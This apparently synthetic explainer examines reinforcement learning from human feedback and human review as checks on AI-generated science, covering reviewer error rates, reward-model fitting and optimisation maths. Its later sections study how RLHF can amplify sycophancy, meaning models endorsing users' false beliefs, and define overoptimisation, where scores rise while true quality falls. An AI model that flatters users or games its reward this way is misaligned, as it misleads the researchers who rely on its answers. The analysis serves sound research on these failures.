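# Human feedback training and human review as checks on AI-produced science

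## What has to be checked, and the two points at which people can check it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer scientific questions, analyse data, propose hypotheses, and write whole papers and mathematical proofs. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to produce more text. Some of their output is wrong, and wrong output often reads as fluently as correct output. Developers and scientists rely mainly on two methods to keep errors out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements, so that it tends to produce the kind of output people judged to be good. Human-in-the-loop review requires a person to accept, correct or reject an output at a fixed step in the work, before anyone uses it.

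On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Eigner, Süli and Hollós point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) that human referees could not review a release of this size in a reasonable time.

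Checking matters partly because results build on one another. One of the OpenAI manuscripts proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it. The psychologist Molly Crockett raised another concern in 2024, warning in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* that AI tools open researchers up to "producing more while understanding less". *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) identifies verification as the bottleneck in AI-assisted science, because researchers can tell a supported answer from an invented one only by redoing the work.

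### What "correct" means, and how long it takes to find out

| Output | It is correct if | How to find out, and roughly how long |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | The statement is true | Look it up: minutes, where a good source exists |
| Citation | The cited work exists and contains the claimed result | Read it: about 15 minutes for a full paper |
| Data analysis | The numbers follow from the data by the method the text describes | Repeat it: about two hours for one analysis |
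| Hypothesis | Its predictions hold on data that did not suggest it | Test it on other data or in a new experiment: days to years |
| Protocol | Someone who follows it gets the stated result | Carry it out and identify what came of it: days to months |
| Full paper | Its facts, citations and analyses are right and support the conclusions | Peer review: weeks to months, though errors can surface years later |
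| Proof | Every step follows, and the statement proved is the one claimed | Expert reading: hours to days for a short proof, far longer for a long one |

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system of the same name that takes a dataset and a research goal, runs for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on what it finds. An average run covers about 1,500 papers and 166 data analyses. The researchers assume that an expert would need 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours to do each analysis. The same work would then take the expert about four months, so checking a run by repeating all of it is hardly practical.

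A reviewer who only confirms that a cited paper exists will miss a common fault, which is that the paper doesn't contain the claimed result. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions. The same proofs tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, so a referee who samples the parts that are easy to follow will tend to pick correct ones.

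Code that runs is only weak evidence that a data analysis is correct. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools across the stages of research, describes code that runs successfully but implements the wrong algorithm, and polished figures that misrepresent the data. It also reports that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent quality than human ideas do when they are carried out. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three hypotheses from Kosmos, all in radiation biology. One was indistinguishable from noise. Another, that the gene CDO1 predicts how gene activity responds to radiation, held up well. Kosmos supplies articulate explanations that link data and literature, so a reader with only the text would have had trouble telling the two hypotheses apart.

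When a result involves physical materials, a long time can pass between producing it and finding out whether it is right. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, announced that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Two outside chemists, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the claims that year and concluded that none of the compounds was truly novel, according to *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026). The formal correction in *Nature* is dated 2026.

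A full paper can be free of errors and still contribute nothing, so *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) separates checking correctness from checking scientific contribution. The error rates defined later measure only correctness.

In practice, even a proof can be more or less correct. Abouzaid and colleagues had 30 expert referees grade 39 AI solutions, with two or three referees for each, as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The top two grades counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. In the project's third batch, released in October 2026, five systems passed on 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) stresses that this pass mark also allows for small, easily corrected errors. Developers cannot easily tell which grade an answer deserves. In *Our First Proof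 submissions* (2026), OpenAI reports that it first thought its model's answer to one problem from the first batch was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

### Training acts on the model, review acts on the output

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as rewarding outputs that match human preferences and penalising those that do not. In the usual version, people compare two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the first model until its outputs score highly. Developers also use a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where correctness matters and they can often check answers automatically.

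RLHF changes what a model tends to produce, but it does not check individual outputs. If it cuts a model's false citations from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100, every user benefits on every request, without anyone having to read the citations. However, nothing marks the remaining 5 as false, so a user who meets one is no better able to recognise it than before.

Human-in-the-loop review corrects individual outputs, whereas RLHF changes the model. After a reviewer strikes out a false citation, the model may well produce the same one for somebody else the next day. The model improves only if developers collect the reviewers' decisions and train it on them, using the decisions as feedback data for RLHF.

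Human feedback training and human review both depend on people's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A reviewer's lapse lets one wrong output through, but a consistent mistake in the training judgements, such as a preference for confident answers, can bias every output the model produces afterwards. The reviewers of those outputs may well share the preference, so it would be unsafe to treat the two methods as independent safeguards and combine their success rates on that basis.

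Neither method has a long record of proven use in checking AI-produced science. Bengio and colleagues list human-in-the-loop design among the measures that could help society absorb failures of AI systems, but they note that there is little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work for AI.

### Validating and filtering

A person checking an output may be trying to validate it, which means establishing that it is right, or to filter outputs, which means discarding those that look wrong so that fewer wrong ones remain.

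Filtering usually takes much less work than validation. One sign error was enough to ruin three manuscripts, and a reader who finds such an error can stop there. To validate the same proof, a reader must be satisfied with every step. When a filter finds no errors, the value of that result depends entirely on how often the filter catches errors that are present.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses this difference to divide the work between language models and human experts. It assumes that models acting as judges cannot reliably establish that a scientific result is valid, so experts must still do so. The models instead remove invalid candidates so that the few available experts don't spend time on them. Such a filter can also do harm by discarding a correct result that nobody looks at again.

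Much of the human review that people treat as validation is closer to filtering. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of refereeing and machine proof, argues that the public believes referees certify correctness, which is what referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long. A referee's acceptance often means that a competent person read the paper and found no fatal error.

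### Measuring a reviewer

Testing a reviewer requires outputs whose status is already known. A gold label is the best available verdict on whether an output is correct, obtained independently of the reviewer under test. Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to reproduce or look up 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had used. The scientists' verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" could serve as gold labels for testing someone who reads the same reports in the ordinary way.

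The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and only 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. These percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19, so the lowest figure rests on very few statements.

With gold labels in hand, four rates describe what a reviewer does. Suppose that a reviewer goes through 100 AI-written answers, of which 20 are wrong:

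| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

- The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts: 5 of 20, or 25%. It always equals one minus the detection rate.
- The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects: 8 of 80, or 10%.
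- The residual error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong: 5 of 77, or about 6.5%.

People who use the accepted answers care about the residual error rate. It is easy to confuse with the false approval rate, which here is almost four times as large. The residual error rate also depends on how many of the answers were wrong before review, which the reviewer does not control. A high detection rate alone does not make a good reviewer, since anyone can reach 100% by rejecting every answer.

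Gold labels for research-level work are scarce. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test set from the 39 graded solutions from First Proof. It excludes one system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and keeps only solutions on which the referees agreed. That leaves 16 proofs, of which 3 are correct and 13 contain a total of 24 distinct errors. With three correct proofs, the false rejection rate for one pass through the set can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The proofs on which referees disagreed are probably harder to judge, so a reviewer may well look better on this set than on the full range of work.

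### Three strengths of assurance

A reviewer's opinion is the weakest assurance that an output is correct. Its value depends on what share of the errors in that kind of work the reviewer catches, which in most settings nobody has measured.

A statistical bound on the error rate of a batch is stronger. Suppose someone draws 300 accepted outputs at random from the batch, obtains a gold label for each, and finds none wrong. If 1% or more of the accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the batch's error rate is below 1%. This bound applies only to that batch, is only as reliable as the gold labels, and doesn't identify which of the remaining outputs are wrong.

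The strongest assurance comes from a mechanical or experimental test, whose result does not depend on whether anyone finds the output convincing. The clearest case is a proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Eigner and colleagues describe what such a test leaves open by separating the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what the software runs on) and the verdict (what the software reports). An accepted Lean proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the formal statement matches the author's claim. Similarly, a statistics package gives reliable estimates for the data and model it receives, but somebody still has to confirm that these are the data and model in the paper.

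This gap is more serious in some cases than in others. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in a form that Lean could check. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts that the proof used a formal statement experts had written and vetted long before in Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that two independent tools confirmed the match. Mathematicians therefore had a certified result before they had a complete proof they could read. About 42% of OpenAI's October results also came with Lean proofs, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

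Most empirical science has no such checker and has to rely on experiments instead. Researchers can still misinterpret what happened in an experiment. The A-Lab, for example, did carry out its syntheses, but many of its supposed discoveries came from errors in analysis.

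## Collecting scientists' judgements and fitting a reward model

The first half of RLHF turns a limited number of human judgements into a reward model, which can then score any output. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) traces the usual procedure to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Fitting the reward model takes four steps:

1. Developers collect requests of the kind the model will receive, such as questions about recent research.
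2. For each request they generate at least two outputs, from one model or from several.
3. People choose between the outputs or, in some projects, declare a tie, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).
4. Developers train the reward model to predict these choices.

The reward model is usually a language model too. In the standard design, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes, it processes the request and the output, and developers keep only the number it produces at the end of the text. A full paper therefore gets a single score, just as a one-line answer does. According to the same paper, the choices in "human feedback" data may come from people, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both.

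### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice between two outputs doesn't directly give a score for either. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. If r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A to request x, then the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

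P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The training loss for one comparison, as *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) sets it out, is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

Developers adjust the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. For one comparison, the loss is 0.69 if the two answers score equally, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

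Suppose that 100 judges compare answers A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. If d is A's score minus B's, the average loss is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d). This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the general result that training moves the predicted probabilities towards the win rates in the human data. The calculation uses only the judges' preferences, so A would still score about 0.41 higher if it contained an invented measurement and B were correct.

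Developers rarely collect 100 judgements of one pair. More often, one judge compares each pair and the reward model generalises from similar pairs, so the 60% is better understood as the share of judges who favour answers like A over answers like B.

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes none of them. No particular score therefore separates right answers from wrong ones. If both answers are false, the one judges prefer still gets the higher score.

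The formula also assumes that a single number can capture how good an output is. Suppose one expert ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two experts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are then equal, although every expert has a clear favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points to several well-documented problems with using the formula to learn preferences.

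### Choosing the judges and the question

Crowd workers are cheaper and easier to find than specialists, but they may respond to different features of an answer. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website of the same name where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read two AI-written answers with citations, and vote for one. The 102 researchers who supplied the initial votes had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

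Zhao and colleagues added features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strongly each influenced votes. The coefficient for length was 0.141 on SciArena, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena, two similar sites for general questions. Citations that supported the text helped an answer on SciArena (0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it (−0.154). On Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (0.27 against 0.29). The voters' expertise may not explain the whole difference, because SciArena also strips out most formatting and its users ask different questions.

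Specialists differ among themselves too. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to judge long AI-written research reports, mostly on computer science. Some reports answered questions close to the expert's field, and others answered questions the expert had written about topics they knew intimately. The researchers then showed the experts cases in which an AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. The experts switched to the AI judge's answer more often when the question was only close to their field, and more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion when they had written the question.

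Developers must also choose between a paired comparison and a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) argues that comparing two research ideas is easier and more reliable than scoring one, because no universal criterion exists. However, a comparison doesn't record why the judge preferred one idea. Hwang and colleagues compared experts' judgements of 60 pairs of reports with an AI judge's scores for completeness. The AI judge's scores matched the experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but their ratings of completeness on 58.3%. A developer who wants complete answers should therefore ask judges about completeness directly.

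A vote on a whole answer also doesn't show which of its statements is wrong. Judging single claims solves this but takes longer. The experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also had to flag irrelevant passages, rate completeness, and compare five to eight central claims in each report with the evidence supplied. Ranking three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so each comparison takes at least 15 minutes. At that rate, 20,000 comparisons would need about 5,000 hours of expert time.

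Without access to the cited papers, a judge can assess only whether a claim sounds plausible. Judges also need time to read those papers. At the earlier estimate of 15 minutes per paper, a judge with 45 minutes could read three cited papers but would have no time left for the reports.

### What researchers' votes look like

SciArena collected 20,832 votes. Researchers chose the first answer 9,107 times and the second 9,392 times, declared 1,746 ties, and marked both answers as bad 587 times. The "both bad" votes are valuable for anyone concerned with correctness, but the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent them.

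Zhao and colleagues had a second expert with a similar background judge 400 of the comparisons. The two experts agreed on 82% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the original experts judged the same material again at least two weeks later, they agreed with themselves 94% of the time. The higher self-agreement suggests that much of the disagreement between experts comes from lasting differences in standards rather than carelessness.

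AI judges were much worse at predicting the votes. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, picked the researchers' choice in 65.1% of 2,000 comparisons without ties, where guessing would give 50%.

Hwang and colleagues found much lower agreement between experts, at 55.0%. Part of the difference arises because they counted it as a disagreement when only one of the two experts declared a tie. With half credit for such cases, the figure rises to 82.9%. Agreement was also higher when they compared only three systems of clearly different quality. High agreement can therefore mean that the comparisons were easy, and it may well fall as competing models become more alike.

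### Scientists rating hypotheses about their own work

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the people who knew each topic best, the scientists who had written about it, to rate AI-generated hypotheses. The team used a language model to extract the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, removing text that gave away the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses, and each participating author rated five of them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

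The main finding is that AI rarely proposes null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, and rarely gives hypotheses low ratings. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Language models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists gave weak ones low ratings. The correlation between AI and human ratings never exceeded 0.35.

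The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any hypothesis, regardless of how they rated its quality. A reward model trained on willingness to pursue would learn these biases along with any scientific judgement. All respondents knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may also have affected their ratings.

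To train reward models, Bao and colleagues ranked each scientist's five hypotheses and used the four neighbouring pairs. Adding the remaining pairs caused severe overfitting, with about 90% accuracy on the training data and less than 60% on new data. They fitted Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a term that takes account of how far apart the two ratings were. These are the results on new pairs:

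| Reward model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on scientists, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on scientists, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general reward model tested | 49% | 53% | 55% |

General reward models, which learn from preferences across everyday tasks, did little better than chance. The wording of the question also matters, since models trained only on novelty ratings scored 41% to 49% when predicting feasibility. The last column of the table measures how well a model predicts scientists' expectations. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so it doesn't show how often the model picks the true one.

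*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing systems struggle to tell good research ideas from weaker ones. The best of 23 systems reached 62.8% accuracy on pairs ordered by peer review and 60.6% on pairs ordered by impact.

Published accuracies depend partly on where the labels come from. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepResearch RewardBench* that GPT-4.1 picked the better of two research reports 91.9% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best conventional reward model. In SciArena, GPT-4.1 matched researchers' votes only 61.9% of the time. The tasks differ, but so do the labels. Liu and colleagues took theirs from AI judges applying rubrics, then removed cases where human checkers completely disagreed. The 91.9% therefore partly measures how well GPT-4.1 agrees with other AI judges.

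### Rubrics taken from published papers

Developers can also avoid collecting a judgement for every output. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. From each of a set of published papers, another model produced a research goal, a reference solution, and a rubric of ten features that a good plan should have. The model being trained was given only the goal. A frozen copy of its original version graded each plan using the rubric and reference solution, which made grading easier than writing the plan.

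The grader counted a rubric item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of satisfied items, minus a penalty for plans that were too long or in the wrong format.

At the end, 25 human experts in machine learning compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each goal and spent 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, and the plans' average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training. They also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. However, the trained model's plans won only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear they were to execute, and 36.4% on feasibility.

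Goel and colleagues also used a panel of three leading AI models to grade plans. The panel's majority verdicts agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of only 0.297, which would mean agreement on about 65% of cases if both verdicts were equally common. They conclude that the panel's grades are noisy for single plans but useful in aggregate. A rubric taken from one successful paper may also penalise a sound plan that achieves the same goal with a different method.

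### What weak agreement means for the fitted model

Weak agreement between experts limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that a share p of experts, more than half, favours one output in every pair. Two experts chosen at random then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always predicts the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen expert with probability p.

Bao and colleagues' reference point is the 61.0% of pairs on which independent conference reviewers agree. Because experts often disagree, even a perfect model can match only some of their individual choices. If each expert picks the majority's choice with the same probability p on every pair, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.61, and the perfect model matches about 73% of choices. If the experts are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it matches only 61%. The ceiling therefore lies between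 61% and 73%. If scientists rating hypotheses agree about as often as these reviewers do, the reward models in biology are already close to it. A model can exceed the agreement between two experts by learning the average opinion, so exceeding it doesn't show that the model judges better than they do. In SciArena, where experts agreed 82% of the time, the same calculation gives a ceiling of roughly 82% to 90%, and o3's 65.1% is well below that.

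Disagreement also shrinks the score gaps. A 90% majority produces a gap of 2.20, but a 60% majority produces only 0.41. If 70% of judges consistently favour longer answers, length alone produces a gap of 0.85, about twice the gap for a scientific difference on which experts split 60 to 40. Once developers optimise the language model for the score, it can gain more from length than from better science.

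Collecting more judgements helps with random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not with mistakes that experts share. If 80% of experts find a false mechanism more plausible than the true one, 10,000 further votes will only make the estimate of its reward lead, 1.39, more precise.

One response to disagreement is to fit a separate reward model to each person. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate the same 2,000 research ideas. Models trained on a researcher's own ratings ordered new pairs correctly 76.6% and 80.0% of the time. Models trained on the other researcher's ratings did almost as well, at 74.7% and 74.6%. Models trained on the ratings of three AI judges reached only 46% to 67%, though the comparison isn't exact because they also received a literature review as input. Two researchers are too few to show how much taste varies across a field,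 but the results suggest that AI ratings are a poor substitute for human ones.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tries to replace opinions about AI-generated questions with evidence from later research. A system proposes questions using only literature from before a cutoff date, and a judge then checks whether later papers answered them. Somebody still has to decide whether a paper answers a question. On 90 such items in astronomy, two careful human annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while leading AI models agreed with one another at 0.60. A developer who tested one AI judge against another would therefore have overestimated its reliability about threefold.

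### Ideas that lost ground once researchers carried them out

Experts rating an idea must guess how it will turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested these guesses on ideas about language-model prompting. Experts had already rated the ideas in an earlier study, and had scored those from an AI system above those from human researchers. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 ideas, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours carrying each one out and wrote a short paper. A group of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. Average scores out of 10 were as follows:

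| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects the difference is not statistically significant. A different group of reviewers, drawn from a similar pool, did the scoring after execution. The change of reviewers is unlikely to explain the result, since the human ideas kept nearly the same scores on three of the four measures.

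The written reviews help explain the drop. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the proposed method would work. Afterwards, they could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and poor generalisation. In six AI projects, researchers had replaced a proposed human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money, but Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded these projects.

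Scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A reward model fitted to the first set of ratings would have learned to favour the AI ideas, and even a perfect fit would have predicted the projects' outcomes poorly. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and covered one narrow area, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current models and other fields.

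Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of past research instead. Running new projects to produce this data would take a lot of work, since these 43 alone took about 4,400 hours. Using published papers with known results would take less, but scientists publish successes far more often than failures, and a reward model needs examples of both.

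## Optimising the model for the learned reward

In the second half of RLHF, developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They also penalise it for moving far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for outputs unlike those the judges compared. For a request x, the usual aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

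where y is an output, r(x, y) is its score, π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and E is the average over the outputs that π produces. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. It is the average of ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the outputs of π, and it is zero only if the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of moving away, so a smaller β lets training change the model more.

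This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal model, π*, gives each output its starting probability times exp(score/β), divided by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), gives a short proof that π* is optimal. The objective equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), and only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

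Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Developers instead approach the solution in many small steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one method. The model writes 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Because of the division, a small difference in scores can change the model as much as a large one.

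DeepSeek set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that training often uses little or no KL penalty.

### How a small preference becomes a large change

Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly but plainly 90% of the time, and gives a wrong but polished answer the other 10%. When judges compare the two, 60% prefer the polished one. A perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry reward model then scores the wrong answer 0.405 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the wrong answer's odds by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. Those odds rise from 1:9 to about 6.4:1, so the trained model is correct only 13.5% of the time.

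The penalty doesn't prevent this. The average score rises by 0.31, while the model has moved 1.61 units of KL divergence, which costs only 0.16 at this β. The table shows how often the trained model is correct for other values of β, and for judges who prefer the correct answer instead:

| β | 60% of judges prefer the wrong answer | 60% of judges prefer the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 93.1% |
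| 0.5 | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| 0.2 | 54.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | more than 99.9% |

Strong optimisation is therefore very useful when most judges are right and very harmful when most are wrong. The harm also depends on the size of the majority. At β = 0.1, the model is correct 86% of the time when 51% of judges prefer the wrong answer. Its accuracy falls to 55% when 55% of judges prefer the wrong answer, and to 0.2% when 70% do.

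The reward model in this example predicts the judges' choices exactly. Real models choose among far more than two outputs, and researchers disagree about whether RLHF teaches them to mislead people in practice.

### The sycophancy theorem

Shapira and colleagues apply the same mathematics to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the person judging it at the cost of accuracy. They study requests in which the user expresses a false belief, and ask when training makes the model more likely to endorse it. In the notation used here, their result for a single request is

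change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where p is the starting model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Training increases sycophancy exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If we treat the polished answer above as the agreeing one, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (57.7 − 1)/6.67 = 0.765, which is the rise from 10% to 86.5%.

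The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, which offers some protection. This protection is weaker than it looks, because a starting rate of 0.1% would still rise to about 5.5% in the example.

When optimisation is weak, only the average scores matter, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and training at β = 2 makes the model agree more often. With stronger optimisation, at β = 1, the rare high-scoring corrections have enough influence that training makes the model agree less often. A developer who tests a lightly trained model may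 therefore wrongly predict whether heavy training will increase or reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap back to the judges. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges' preferences, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the log-odds that a judge prefers the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged over all pairs, are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. If nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth wins only 1%, they win 54% overall, but their average log-odds are negative because the rare heavy losses count for more.

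These results assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, so experiments are needed too. The researchers took questions, mostly of general knowledge, and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

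They then sampled several answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose with the number of samples on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and fell on the other prompts. The separate model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and may have differed in style as well as in agreement. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

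Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a request is

λ = max{0, β ln(m₁/m₀)}.

In the worked example, the penalty is 0.405, which cancels the judges' preference and returns the model to 90% correct. The penalty prevents training from making the model worse, but it doesn't repair errors the starting model already makes. The paper proves that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible but doesn't test it, though it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false, which they can for textbook questions but often can't for a researcher's untested hypothesis.

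Judges may favour answers that agree with the user because they share the user's mistaken belief. The researchers therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a request also judges the answers. SciArena collects its votes this way. If the conjecture is right, a second expert should judge at least some of the answers.

### Overoptimisation

So far we have assumed that the reward model matches the judges perfectly. A real one also makes errors of its own, and training favours outputs that score well because of those errors. Overoptimisation is training so hard on a reward model that the scores it gives keep rising while true quality stalls or falls.

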